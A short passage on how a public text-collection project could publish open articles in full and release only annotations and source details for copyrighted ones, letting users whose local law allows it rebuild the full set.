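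A public project could also combine methods by publishing open articles in full and releasing only annotations and source details for the rest. Users everywhere could compare results on the open articles, and those whose local law has a suitable copyright exception could rebuild the larger collection.
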